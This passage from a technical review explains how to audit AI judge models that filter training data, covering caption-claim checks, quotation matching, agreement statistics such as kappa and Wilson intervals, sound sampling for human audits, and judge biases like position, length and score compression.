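| DataComp (web images) | 17.7% | 21.9% | 3.5% | 8.1% |
| LAION-pop (web images) | 7.7% | 11.3% | 3.1% | 6.0% |
| PD12M (public-domain images) | 10.3% | 13.1% | 3.4% | 6.6% |
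| Danbooru (anime) | 21.7% | 23.5% | 5.8% | 9.4% |

Both judges counted fewer unsupported claims in the new captions for every collection. The new captions also contained more supported claims, by 3.4 to 6.4 per caption. The choice of judge therefore doesn't change which set of captions scores better.

The measured error rate depends on which model judges the claims. Gemma rejected more claims than Qwen in every case, and more than twice as many in the new DataComp captions. On CC12M, the new captions average 15.2 claims in their first 64 words, of which Qwen rejected 3.0% and Gemma 6.6%. If errors fell at random across claims, a filter that dropped any caption with a rejected claim would remove about 37% of the captions with Qwen as the judge and about 65% with Gemma. Errors tend to cluster in bad captions, so the real figures would be lower, but the gap would probably remain large.

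The results for CC12M also show why the rejection rate can't be the only measure of quality.

| Captions for the same CC12M images | Claims per caption | Rejected by Qwen | Rejected by Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short captions of about 12 words | 6.4 | 1.4% | 2.8% |
| Same captioner, simpler instruction | 11.3 | 2.2% | 4.5% |
| New captions | 15.2 | 3.0% | 6.6% |
| LLaVA-NeXT captions | 10.8 | 6.9% | 9.7% |
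| PixelProse captions | 12.6 | 12.9% | 16.1% |

The captions that make the fewest claims have the lowest error rate. For the second row, the team tested its own captioning model with an older, simpler request for a detailed description. The new instruction, which asks for the main subject first and then the setting, lighting and camera angle, produced about a third more claims and a slightly higher share of errors. As a result, the number of rejected claims per caption roughly doubled, from 0.25 to 0.46 with Qwen as the judge and from 0.5 to 1.0 with Gemma. The accuracy advantage over the older datasets therefore seems to come from the captioning model, while the new instruction mainly adds detail.

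Because of the 64-word limit, the audit covered only about a third of the average new CC12M caption (187 words) and a fifth of the average caption from the simpler instruction (328 words). Errors may be more or less common later in the captions.

### Where the two judges disagree

The judges gave the same answer to 92.4% of the questions about CC12M images. Most claims are true, so both judges usually answer yes and would often agree by chance. The figures for each type of claim are therefore more useful than the overall rate. The rejection rates below combine all the existing caption sets.

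| Type of claim | Rejected by Qwen | Rejected by Gemma | Judges agree (CC12M) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style | 9.2% | 4.5% | 96.5% |
| Lighting | 8.5% | 8.9% | 94.8% |
| Object | 7.2% | 9.8% | 94.4% |
| Camera | 9.9% | 12.0% | 93.8% |
| Attribute | 13.1% | 16.1% | 91.3% |
| Relation | 13.7% | 18.6% | 91.2% |
| Text in the image | 30.5% | 35.2% | 87.6% |
| Count | 25.1% | 29.9% | 85.1% |

Captions are most often wrong about counts and written words, and the judges are also least consistent about these. To make the filter more reliable, a developer could send such claims to specialised tools, such as an object detector for counts and a text-recognition program for signs. The audit's format allows for this, although Oh and colleagues used general VLMs throughout.

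Two judges can agree and both be wrong, so the team also asked seven volunteers to check some of the CC12M claims. The volunteers didn't know which caption set a claim came from or how the models had answered. Together they made 217 judgments on 137 claims, and 80 of the claims got independent labels from two people.

Qwen agreed with the human answers 84.8% of the time and Gemma 84.2%, but only 43 claims had a settled human answer to compare against. The standard deviation is 9.7 percentage points, so true agreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 66% to nearly 100%. Leaving out the claims that people couldn't settle probably also makes the judges look better than they are.

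The volunteers' answers supported the overall ranking. None of the 111 judgments about the new captions was "no", compared with 4.3% of those about LLaVA-NeXT captions (two judgments) and 15.4% of those about PixelProse captions (six). The last two percentages are only a rough guide because the counts are so small.

The volunteers chose "uncertain" in 20% of their judgments on the new captions, while Qwen chose it for about 1% of the claims in those captions and Gemma for about 2.5%. Part of the difference comes from the sample, which included more of the difficult types of claim than a typical caption does. But the models in *MUCH* also seldom used the neutral label. A pipeline that relies on the judge to flag uncertain claims may be keeping or dropping many that a person would have marked uncertain.

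Mistakes also occur before either judge sees the image. The volunteers found that about 5% of the listed claims weren't in the captions. Comparing the judges' answers can't reveal these errors because both judges worked from the same list. In 99 of 17,976 requests, the model that lists the claims wrote blank space until it reached the token limit and returned nothing usable.

### Claims that a caption leaves out

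Claim checking covers only what a caption says. "A dog" would pass every test, even for a picture of a crowded market. Chen and colleagues use a measure called effective detailness, which also counts omissions. One model lists the attributes visible in the image, and another lists those in the caption. Precision *P* is the share of the caption's attributes that are correct, and recall *R* is the share of the image's attributes that the caption mentions. The two combine into one score:

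*F*<sub>0.5</sub> = 1.25*PR* / (0.25*P* + *R*).

Suppose an image has 20 attributes. A caption that gets 2 right and none wrong has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.1, so it scores 0.36. One that gets 10 right and none wrong scores 0.83. A third caption, with 12 right and 4 wrong, covers more of the image but scores 0.71, because the formula weights precision more than recall.

This gives a caption of "a dog" an appropriately low score. However, the list of visible attributes also comes from a model. If that model misses a bicycle in the background, a caption that correctly mentions it may lose points.

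### When the quotation is real but the claim is not

Claims drawn from a text can be checked with much less compute. The generator has to quote the words each claim is based on, and a script searches for them in the source. This catches invented quotations without calling a judge.

Wang (2026), in *A Registry-Bound LLM Pipeline for Evidence-Grounded Trait Extraction across Tropical Plants*, used this check on traits extracted from short Chinese descriptions of about 410,000 species. A language model read the descriptions and filled in traits such as adult size, water temperature and toxicity. It had to supply a quotation and a confidence level for each value, but could leave a trait blank.

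| Outcome | Share of 10.8 million possible values |
|---|---|
| Passed both checks | 53.0% |
| Model left the trait blank | 37.5% |
| Quotation not found in the source | 9.5% |
| Trait or value not on the permitted list | 0.1% |

The quotation search caught about a hundred times as many problems as the list of permitted values did, but it can also reject a correct value, for instance if the model changed one character while copying.

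When Wang searched the descriptions again for every stored quotation, only 90.1% appeared word for word. Wang attributes the misses mainly to two causes. Some quotations came from a separate set of fields that the second search didn't cover, and the database stores quotation marks in a form that prevents an exact match. The first cause accounts for at most 246,000 of the 536,000 misses. Wang gives no count for the second, so it is unclear whether it explains the remaining 290,000 or more.

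Even an exact match shows only that the quoted words appear in the text. If a description says that a plant "is not toxic to cats", a model could record the plant as toxic and quote "toxic to cats", and the search would find that phrase. The quotation might also describe a related species or have nothing to do with the trait. These errors are easier to make with short quotations, and those in Wang's data average 17 characters.

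A second check therefore has to test whether the quotation supports the value, preferably using the whole sentence. Wang examined 100 records and judged that the quotation supported the value in all of them. The true failure rate could still be as high as about 3.7%, or roughly 190,000 of the 5.1 million records of the kinds sampled. Wang, who had built the pipeline, was the only reviewer.

That sample left out toxicity and the other traits that Wang treats as sensitive for safety or legal reasons. Wang reviewed 50 toxicity records separately and accepted all of them.

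A value can pass both checks and still be false, because a Qwen model wrote the species descriptions. If that model described a poisonous plant as harmless, the second model could copy the mistake and support it with an exact quotation. Wang advises anyone who needs the toxicity data to compare it with an outside authority, such as the list of toxic plants kept by the American Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Animals.

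## How often are the graders right, and how can one tell?

To measure how often a judge is wrong, developers have people label a sample of the records it scored, then compare the two sets of decisions. A single percentage from that comparison can mislead because it depends heavily on how many of the records are bad.

### Four measures on one table

Take 10,000 records, of which 2,000 (20%) are bad. The judge catches 71% of the bad ones and wrongly drops 10% of the good ones.

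| | Judge drops | Judge keeps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad records | 1,420 | 580 | 2,000 |
| Good records | 800 | 7,200 | 8,000 |
| Total | 2,220 | 7,780 | 10,000 |

Agreement, also called accuracy, is the share of records on which the judge's decision matches the human one. Here it is 86%, because both drop 1,420 of the 10,000 records and both keep 7,200. Recall is the share of bad records that the judge drops, here 71% (1,420 of 2,000). Precision is the share of dropped records that are bad, here 64% (1,420 of 2,220). Of the 7,780 records that the judge keeps, 580 (7.5%) are bad.

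Agreement of 86% sounds high, but a filter that kept every record would reach 80%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. The judge drops 22.2% of the records, and people call 20% of them bad. If these decisions were unrelated, they would match on 0.222 × 0.2 of the records as bad and on 0.778 × 0.8 as good, or 66.7% in total. Kappa divides the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible:

κ = (0.862 − 0.667) / (1 − 0.667) = 0.59.

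A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance.

Some papers report F1, which combines precision *P* and recall *R* as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). The score depends on which class is the target. In this table, F1 is 0.67 for finding bad records and 0.91 for finding good ones, so an F1 score means little unless the paper names the class.

### The same judge on cleaner data

If the same judge grades 10,000 records of which only 500 (5%) are bad, it still catches 71% of the bad ones and drops 10% of the good ones.

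| | 20% bad | 5% bad |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 86% | 89% |
| Kappa | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| Good records among those dropped | 36% | 73% |
| Bad records among those kept | 7.5% | 1.7% |

Agreement goes up, but almost three quarters of the records the judge drops are now good (950 good, 355 bad). This is routine in layered pipelines, because each filter lowers the share of bad records among those that reach the next. A judge that worked well on raw data may therefore do more harm than good as the fourth filter.

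### A filter checked on both sides

Few projects publish enough to fill in a table like the first one. *PADMÉ* (Chang, Mao and Qi, 2026), which generates pairs of customer-service conversations for testing judges, is an exception. The generator had instructions to do better in one conversation of each pair on a quality such as friendliness or clarity, and the label records which one should be better. Two small judge models then compared the conversations in turn, and the pipeline dropped the pair if either judge preferred the wrong one.

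Six people, in two panels of three, compared the conversations in 150 unfiltered pairs. The majority agreed with the label for 110 of them, or 73.3%. The published percentages give the full breakdown:

| | Label right | Label wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped by the first judge | 14 | 22 |
| Dropped by the second judge | 8 | 2 |
| Kept | 88 | 16 |

Of the 104 pairs the filter kept, 84.6% had the right label, compared with 48% of those it dropped, so it clearly separates better pairs from worse ones. But it caught only 24 of the 40 wrong labels (60%) and threw away 22 of the 110 right ones (20%). Kappa for the whole filter is 0.38.

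Most of the benefit came from the first judge. The second removed two more wrong labels but also eight right ones, which lowered kappa from 0.44 to 0.38. Accuracy among the kept pairs still rose slightly, from 84.2% to 84.6%, so checking only those pairs would have missed the decline. Ten pairs are too few to conclude that the second judge is harmful, but Chang and colleagues also conclude that the gains had levelled off.

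The check covered only first attempts. When the filter rejected a pair, the pipeline generated a replacement for the same task, up to twice. These replacements make up 230 of the final 1,000 pairs, and they could well contain more wrong labels because their tasks had already failed at least once.

### One grader, run twice

Larger samples give more stable figures, although the grader's own judgments may vary. *KnowVis* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether image generators get facts right. The checklist for one prompt, a torii gate at the entrance of a Japanese shrine, includes whether the gate has two upright pillars and a top crossbar and whether the surroundings look like the approach to a shrine. An image passes only if it meets every required item. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview applied the checklists to 480 images, and people labelled the same items.

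The judge agreed with people on 94.5% of single items, with a kappa of 0.82, and caught 80% of the errors. Agreement on whole images was lower, at 88.1%, because a wrong decision about one item can change the result for the image. The whole-image figure is the relevant one for a developer who keeps or drops whole images.

The team then reran the judge with the same settings and tried two other models. People had found 297 of the images faulty and 183 correct. The published percentages imply the following counts.

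| Judge | Faulty images passed | Correct images failed | Faulty share of images passed | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, first run | 44 | 13 | 21% | 0.76 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, second run | 56 | 23 | 26% | 0.66 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 62 | 18 | 27% | 0.66 |
| GPT-5.5 | 56 | 17 | 25% | 0.69 |

The judge made 79 mistakes in the second run, up from 57 in the first. Yu and colleagues don't identify the cause. The first run may understate the judge's error rate because the team had used half of the 480 cases to refine the judge's instructions. Randomness in the model's output or an unannounced change to the model behind the API could also explain the increase.

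The team had attached background notes, subject categories and reference photos to the judge's checklists. Removing all three lowered agreement on single items by 2.0 percentage points, and the team concludes that the extra material helps. It may, but rerunning the judge with nothing removed lowered agreement by 2.8 points, so the 2.0-point drop could also be a difference between runs. Several runs of each version would be needed to tell whether the material has an effect.

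Accuracy also varied by type of question. On the 774 items about relations between objects, such as where one thing is or what it is doing to another, agreement was 89.3% and kappa was 0.75. On all other items, agreement was about 95%. Agreement was lowest, at 71%, on items about the distinguishing features of objects in general social knowledge. Errors are therefore most likely to get past the graders when a caption or diagram depends on arrangement and detail.

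An embedding score would have been almost useless for this task. CLIPScore's rank correlation with the human results ranged from −0.09 to 0.16 across three broad fields of knowledge (1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relationship). The Gemini judge reached 0.74 to 0.85, though the comparison favours Gemini because it used the same checklists as the people did.

### What 24 examples can show

The 71% in the worked example is the catch rate of the perfect-score filter in *DKL*, which covered questions about two technical books. Human experts had found 24 badly formed pairs among 100, and the filter apparently removed 17 of them. These were test questions, but the method is the same as for training data.

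That is a small number on which to base a rate. The Wilson interval gives a plausible range for a proportion *p* measured on *n* examples:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

For 95% confidence, *z* is 1.96. With *p* = 17/24 and *n* = 24, the interval is (0.788 ± 0.199)/1.160, or 51% to 85%. The filter might therefore miss anywhere from about one in seven to about half of the badly formed pairs.

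The paper gives no false-drop rate, but its other figures allow a rough estimate. The experts judged 18% of the first book's pairs and 30% of the second's to be badly formed. Applied to all 2,694 pairs, those rates imply about 757 bad ones. At a catch rate of 71%, the filter would have removed about 536 of them. It removed 827 pairs, so about 290 of those would have been good, or roughly 15% of all the good pairs. Using the ends of the interval around 71% gives a range of 9% to 23%, before allowing for error in the 18% and 30%.

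A second check in the same paper compared human experts' decisions with those of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, which judged whether answers matched the stored ones. The two agreed on 64 of 76 answers (84%) when the answering model worked from memory, and on 34 of 35 (97%) when it had passages from the book.

The experts also found the answers from memory harder to grade. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (a measure similar to kappa that works with more than two raters), was 0.66 for these answers and 0.92 for the others. The answers from memory were longer and often included invented or irrelevant details. If experts can't agree on what counts as correct, a judge's low score may reflect an unclear standard as much as a weak model.

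### Summary figures that hide the errors

Two filters with identical summary scores can affect a dataset very differently. In *SynAE*, Wang, Maddi and colleagues (2026) had a small Mistral model check 100 machine-written conversations with an assistant that recommends tourist attractions. The model answered yes or no, without reasoning, to whether the assistant had accomplished the task. Compared with human labels, its answers had an F1 of 0.86 and a kappa of 0.61. The team considers this reliable enough for a default checker.

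The paper does not break the mistakes down by type. Either of these two invented results would produce exactly those scores, with good conversations as the target class.

| | Lenient judge | Strict judge |
|---|---|---|
| Good / bad conversations | 59 / 41 | 72 / 28 |
| Bad ones kept | 15 | 2 |
| Good ones dropped | 3 | 16 |
| Agreement | 82% | 82% |
| F1 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Kappa | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Bad share of what remains | 21% | 3% |

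A developer who needs clean data would want the strict judge, and one with scarce data might prefer the lenient one. They can't tell from the published scores which they would get, but they could tell from four counts: good examples kept, good examples rejected, bad examples kept and bad examples rejected.

A correlation with human scores doesn't show how often a grader is right. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MINOS*, assembled 57,000 examples for training a judge of captions, answers about images and generated pictures. GPT-4o supplied many of the scores, on a scale of 1 to 5. To test them, people scored 50 examples that had passed the filters, and the paper reports a "consistency of 63.9". This is probably a Pearson correlation multiplied by 100, since most of the paper uses that measure and 63.9 can't be a percentage of 50 examples (31 would give 62% and 32 would give 64%). With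 50 examples, a correlation of 0.639 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.44 to 0.78.

A correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together, and a constant gap between them does not affect it. If people gave four records 1, 2, 3 and 4 and the judge gave them 2, 3, 4 and 5, the correlation would be a perfect 1 even though every one of the judge's scores was one point too high. A cutoff of 4 would then keep a record that people had rated 3.

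Scores from the judge that the team trained on this data had an average correlation of 0.42 with human scores over 16 sets of tests, the highest of the open models compared. But the judge gave a 5 to only 4.4% of the examples that deserved one. A developer who kept only examples with perfect scores would lose almost all of the best data, although the judge might still be useful for ranking examples.

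Chang and colleagues tested 25 models on their 1,000 pairs. Each model scored the two conversations in a pair separately, and a tie counted as a wrong answer.

| Model | Correct order | Tied | Correct order when not tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.1% | 4.1% | 89% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 69.5% | 23.4% | 91% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 68.1% | 27.4% | 94% |
| Qwen3-4B | 36.8% | 56.9% | 85% |

Qwen3-4B does very poorly in the first column because it mostly gave both conversations the same score, but it seldom put a pair in the wrong order. The last column makes the models look somewhat better than they are, since they probably tie on the hardest pairs. Still, a finer scale or scores weighted by token probabilities would fix frequent ties, and either costs less than using a bigger model.

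Errors in the labels also limit what these scores can show. If about 15% of the labels are wrong, as the human check suggests, a judge that matched the human majority on every pair would score only about 85%. Claude Opus 5 already scores about that, so the test can't measure how much better it could get.

### Checks that look like accuracy

A judge can be checked against a second model instead of human labels, although the two models may agree and both be wrong. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) describes a dataset of AI agents delegating work to other agents. GLM-5.2 judged 4,413 records of such work and passed 2,871. To test the judge, the team had GPT-6 Sol also judge 100 records chosen at random before filtering, and the two models reached the same overall decision on 91.

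This shows that swapping one judge for the other would change few decisions, which is how the paper first describes the test. The paper also cites the result as support for the filter, but it does not show that the decisions are right. On each of the 9 disputed records, exactly one model is wrong, so their average accuracy is at most 95.5%. The test sets no useful lower limit. If both models overlooked the same kind of mistake in 15 of the other 91 records, they would still agree on all 91 while averaging about 80% accuracy.

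Human reviewers are a weaker check on a judge if they can see its decisions. Suppose a judge mislabels 200 of 1,000 records, and reviewers who see its labels accept a third of those mistakes. They will find about 133, and the judge's accuracy will appear to be 87% when it is 80%. Reviewers may also agree with each other because they all saw the same suggestion, which can make the labels seem more reliable than they are.

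Three people rated each image for quality, visual appeal and overall satisfaction. They didn't see one another's ratings, but they did see the judge's evidence, a limitation that Yu and colleagues acknowledge in one part of their work. The raters' agreement (an alpha of 0.72) may therefore partly reflect that evidence. If the judge wrongly reported a factual error, all three could have marked the image down for it.

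Checking only the records that the filter kept is probably the most common shortcut, because those are the ones people will use. The 50 examples checked in *MINOS* all came from the filtered set, so they cannot show how many good examples the filter removed. The same check in *PADMÉ* would have found the 16 wrong labels among the kept pairs but missed the 22 correct labels among the dropped pairs.

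### Running a sound audit

A developer can avoid these problems with a few hundred labels. Reviewers should see the record, its source or image, and written criteria, but not the judge's score or whether the record was kept. The volunteers in the recaptioning audit, for example, did not see the models' answers. Reviewers should see kept and dropped records in mixed order. At least two people should label each record separately, and a third should settle disagreements. Reviewers should also have an option for cases that nobody can settle.

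Human mistakes matter most when bad records are rare. If 5% of 10,000 records are bad and reviewers get 5% of all records wrong, they will mark 475 bad records and 475 good ones as bad. Measured against those labels, a perfect judge would seem to catch only half of the bad records. Reviewer error is a realistic worry. When Yu and colleagues had five people label 288 checklist items, all five agreed on 83% of the items and split three to two on 7%. Second opinions are especially valuable for records that the first reviewer calls bad.

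The sample has to include both kept and dropped records, and the developer has to weight the results. In the first worked example, the judge kept 7,780 records and dropped 2,220. Suppose reviewers label 200 from each group and find 15 bad records among the kept ones and 72 good ones among the dropped.

| | Kept | Dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Records in the dataset | 7,780 | 2,220 |
| Labelled | 200 | 200 |
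| Found bad | 15 | 128 |
| Estimated bad in the dataset | 584 | 1,421 |

The judge caught an estimated 1,421 of 2,005 bad records, or 71%. Pooling the 400 labels would give 128 of 143, or 90%, which overstates the catch rate because dropped records make up a much larger share of the sample than of the dataset.

Each record in the kept sample represents about 39 in the dataset, compared with about 11 for each record in the dropped sample, so the kept side is the main source of uncertainty. In the kept sample, 15 of 200 records were bad, which gives a 95% range of 4.6% to 12.0%. That range alone puts the catch rate anywhere from 60% to 80%. With 600 labels on the kept side and the same share of bad records, the catch rate's range would narrow to about 65% to 76%.

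A developer who suspects that the judge is weak on some kinds of record should sample each kind separately. Only 12.7% of the checklist items in *KnowVis* were about relations, so a random sample of 300 items would include about 38 of them, too few to measure an error rate well. Sampling 150 items about relations and 150 others would give a usable error rate for each group. The developer can then estimate the overall rate by weighting each group's rate by its share of the data.

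Developers can also test a judge on records they have deliberately damaged, because they know the right answer without asking anyone. *MINOS* replaced a quarter of the text segments in the answers its judge scored, and the judge lowered its score for 71% of those answers. When *MINOS* swapped in random images, the judge's correlation with human scores fell from 0.42 to 0.085, which confirms that the judge was using the pictures. Planted errors tend to be cruder than natural ones, though, so the catch rate on them probably overstates how many natural errors a judge would catch.

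As with choosing a cutoff, the final check needs labels that played no part in refining the judge's instructions.

Once an audit has measured the judge's error rates, they can correct its results on later batches. Let *s* be the share of bad records that the judge catches, *f* the share of good records that it drops, and *q* the share of all records that it drops. The true share of bad records is then approximately

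(*q* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*).

In the example with cleaner data, the judge dropped 13% of the records. With *s* = 0.71 and *f* = 0.10, the formula gives (0.1305 − 0.10)/0.61, or 5%, which is the correct rate. Using the judge's 13% uncorrected would have overstated the share of bad records by a factor of 2.6. The correction improves the estimate for the batch but can't identify which records the judge got wrong. It also becomes unstable when *s* and *f* are close.

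The formula assumes that *s* and *f* stay the same from one batch to the next. The two Gemini runs in *KnowVis* test this assumption. In the first run, the judge caught 85.2% of the faulty images and failed 7.1% of the correct ones. In the second, it failed 55% of all images. With the first run's error rates, that figure gives an estimate of 61% faulty, close to the 62% that people found. The match was partly luck, because the judge missed more faulty images in the second run and also failed more correct ones, and the two changes largely cancelled out. A new generator, a new type of record or an updated judge could easily change both rates in ways that don't cancel out, so each of those changes needs a new set of labels.

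## What systematic errors do judge models make?

A judge's mistakes do more damage when they skew the dataset in the same direction. Suppose a pipeline holds 10,000 equally good answers, half of them short and half long. One judge wrongly drops 10% at random, which leaves 4,500 of each. Another judge also makes 1,000 mistakes, but it drops 20% of the short answers and none of the long ones, so long answers now make up 56% of the data. Three filters with this bias would raise that share to 66%.

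The first judge's errors are random, while the second judge's are systematic. Averaging repeated calls reduces only random error. If a score equals the true quality plus a constant error *b* and a random error with standard deviation σ, the average of *k* independent scores has an expected squared error of

*b*² + σ²/*k*.

If a judge's scores have a bias of *b* = 0.5 and random noise with standard deviation σ = 1, averaging ten calls cuts the expected squared error from 1.25 to 0.35, but no number of calls can bring it below 0.25. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), a study of essay grading, also notes that repeated scoring makes a biased score more precise without removing the bias.

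A developer can correct a constant error by moving the threshold, but errors that depend on an answer's position, length or style need their own fixes.

### Order of presentation

When a judge compares two answers, their order can affect the result. The usual test is to run each comparison twice, swapping the answers the second time. A consistent judge picks the same answer both times.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng et al., 2023), which helped to popularise model judges, discussed their biases towards answers in a certain position, longer answers and the judge's own output. It also showed that GPT-4 could agree with human experts almost as often as the experts agreed with each other.

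*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, spring 2026) tested 21 judges for position bias on 2,391 MT-Bench comparisons. It measured how far each judge's rate of choosing the first answer was from 50%, counting both orders. The gap was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.4 for Claude Opus 4.6, 8.3 for GPT-5.4 and 19.2 for the small model Qwen 3 8B, which therefore chose one of the two positions about 69% of the time.

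Answer order can affect a judge's decisions even when the average gap between positions is small, because the judge may favour the first answer on some questions and the second on others. *LLMAdBench* (2026), which tests judgments of chatbot answers containing advertising, counts the individual decisions that change when the answers are swapped. Eight judges changed 31% of their decisions on average, and the most consistent changed 24%. Some of those changes may be ordinary variation between runs.

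The direction of the bias also depends on the task. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. In *BayesJudge* (2026), which used article summaries, order affected the same model's choice in 329 comparisons, and in 273 of them it chose the second summary both times. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the second summary both times in 794 of the 908 comparisons where order affected its choice, although its gap on MT-Bench was only 4.1 points. A developer therefore has to run the swap test with their own prompt and data.

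Judge models can show position bias even when they detect a mistake. *Tampered ML* (2026) asked models to choose between an original machine-learning study design and a version with a planted flaw. The models often chose correctly in one order and wrongly in the other. In those cases, the stronger models' explanations for the correct choice identified the flaw more than 86% of the time, as assessed by another model.

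The standard remedy is to judge each pair in both orders and accept a verdict only if the two agree. This doubles the number of judge calls and can leave many pairs undecided. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), swapping lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 11.1 percentage points on pairs designed to mislead judges, and two other models also did worse, possibly because such a test counts an undecided pair as a wrong answer. A filter can instead drop undecided pairs or send them to another judge.

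Randomising the order of the answers takes no extra compute and stops position bias from favouring one source of data, though it doesn't make any single verdict more accurate. If one generator's answers always came first, a judge that chose the first position 69% of the time would over-represent that generator's work in the dataset.

### Length and confident tone

Evidence on whether answer length biases judges is mixed. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between the difference in length and the verdict (below 0.011 for all 21 judges). But a correlation across ordinary answers can be misleading, because some long answers contain padding and others are more complete.

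*Judging the Judges* tested padding separately from missing content. When one answer was a padded version of the other, three of five judges favoured the padded answer, GPT-4o was nearly neutral and Claude leaned towards the shorter one. When the shorter answer had lost content, all five usually chose the complete one. Penalising every long answer would therefore discard some of the best ones.

*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé et al., 2026) compared people with four open models as judges of 12,249 pairs of answers to scientific questions. Gemma and Qwen strongly favoured longer answers, while people showed no clear preference. Skywork, which was trained specifically to judge answers, showed almost none. Adding an instruction to the prompt to avoid length bias had little effect, leaving at least 97% of each judge's verdicts unchanged.

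A more useful test gives the judge pairs in which the longer answer is worse. *Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation* (2026) pairs a short, correct answer with a long chain of reasoning that reaches the wrong result. A developer can also audit short and long records separately.

The effect of a confident tone is harder to isolate because confident answers also tend to be more specific. The closest evidence comes from citations, which can make an answer look reliable. Hou and colleagues found that a one-standard-deviation increase in the variety of cited sources raised an answer's chance of winning by 5.2 to 7.5 percentage points with model judges, but by only 1.8 points with people. Unlike the models, the people could open the sources.

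A developer can test whether a judge penalizes cautious wording by giving it the same facts in two versions, one plain and one with phrases such as "it appears that". If the judge consistently scores the cautious version lower, the filter will remove honest expressions of doubt. The developer can use the rubric to instruct the judge to credit justified uncertainty, but should rerun the test to see whether that works. Other wording in an example can also influence its score.

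### Scores bunched at the top

Judges often give high scores to almost everything. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), answers that people had rejected scored only slightly below the ones they preferred. On a five-point scale, Llama 70B gave the preferred answer a higher score in 50.1% of pairs, and InternLM2.5 20B did so in 16.9%. Many of the remaining pairs were ties.

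*Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) examines judge models that avoid both ends of the scale when scoring clinical material. With such a judge, a cutoff of 9 out of 10 might keep almost no data.

Judges also differ in how strict they are overall. Sunkavalli had 12 models grade 977 Brazilian exam essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The strictest and most lenient models differed by 219 points on average, although their scores had similar correlations with human scores (0.47 to 0.56). On a ten-point scale, the gap would be about 2.2 points, so a cutoff of 7 with the most lenient judge would be roughly as strict as a cutoff of 4.8 with the strictest.

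A judge model can agree closely with human experts on average and still misjudge individual answers by a wide margin. *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026) found that four of five judges were more lenient than human experts, by 2.0 to 6.6 percentage points. The fifth, GPT-5.4, was stricter by 1.1 points on average, but its scores for individual answers typically differed from the experts' by about 10 points.

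A judge's scores can also depend on the numbers in the rating scale and the language of the evaluation. *Same Judgement, Different Scores* (2026) compares an ordinary five-point scale with an unusual one that runs from 0.74 to 1.48. On the unusual scale, judges gave the maximum score in about a third of English evaluations, 39% of Japanese ones and 14% of Chinese ones. Keeping only examples with the maximum score could therefore change a dataset's mix of languages. Larger judges were generally less sensitive to the scale.

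The best remedy is to calibrate the judge with human-labelled examples. Sunkavalli found that 30 to 100 essays were enough to correct most of the error that calibration could fix. In the worst case, the share of essays wrongly failed at a cutoff fell from 56% to 10%. Calibration removed the overall gap in strictness, but not the judge's disagreements about particular essays.

When a judge model scores several qualities in a single call, a good overall impression can raise every score, which is known as a halo effect. Scoring each quality in a separate call roughly halved this effect in Sunkavalli's test, but scoring five qualities this way takes five calls.

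### Different scores on a repeated run

Other judges also change their decisions between runs, as the Gemini judge in *KnowVis* did. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, which ran the models at a temperature of 0.7, at least one rating in five differed from the judge's most frequent rating for that answer.

Overall accuracy can hide changes in a judge's individual decisions. In *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), changing the temperature moved one judge's overall agreement by at most 0.6 percentage points across 3,771 records, while changing the prompt's format could move agreement by more than 5 points. More than 0.6% of the judge's decisions may have changed with temperature, because changes in opposite directions cancel out in the overall figure.

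Other judges give consistent scores when called repeatedly. *The Impact of LLM Self-Consistency and Reasoning Effort on Automated Scoring Accuracy* (2026) found that repeated calls to recent GPT and Gemini models agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.89 to 0.97, but with people at only 0.56 to 0.75. Averaging more calls could do little to close that gap. Norman and colleagues found that Qwen 3 8B had the largest position bias of their 21 judges and was also among the most repeatable.

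A developer can set the temperature to 0, if the API allows it, and repeat calls only for records close to the threshold. Keeping the same model version also helps. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models, and the average score changed between the models in every pair, by up to 133 points out of 1,000. Rescoring the same 20 essays would have revealed four of the five changes.

### Testing a judge by changing its input

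A developer can test a judge for several of these errors by making controlled changes to an answer. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes a free tool from the research organisation RAND that automates this. One model rewrites the answers, another can check the rewrites, and people can then edit or reject them.

The tool makes some changes that should not affect the score. It adds blank lines, extra spaces or indentation, rewords the text, or makes it longer or shorter without changing the facts. It also sends the judge exact copies to measure random variation. A separate test, called a label flip, rewrites an answer so that it clearly breaks the rubric, which should make the judge reverse its decision.

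The table shows how often, on average, four judges gave the expected result. PERSUADE consists of student essays scored from 1 to 6, while HarmBench and FORTRESS require yes-or-no decisions about harmful content.

| Change | PERSUADE | HarmBench | FORTRESS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (exact copy) | 38% | 68% | 83% |
| Layout only (three tests) | 35–53% | 50–62% | 73–83% |
| Reworded | 60% | 72% | 58% |
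| Made longer | 43% | 77% | 65% |
| Made shorter | 48% | – | 73% |
| Meaning reversed (label flip) | – | 63% | 50% |

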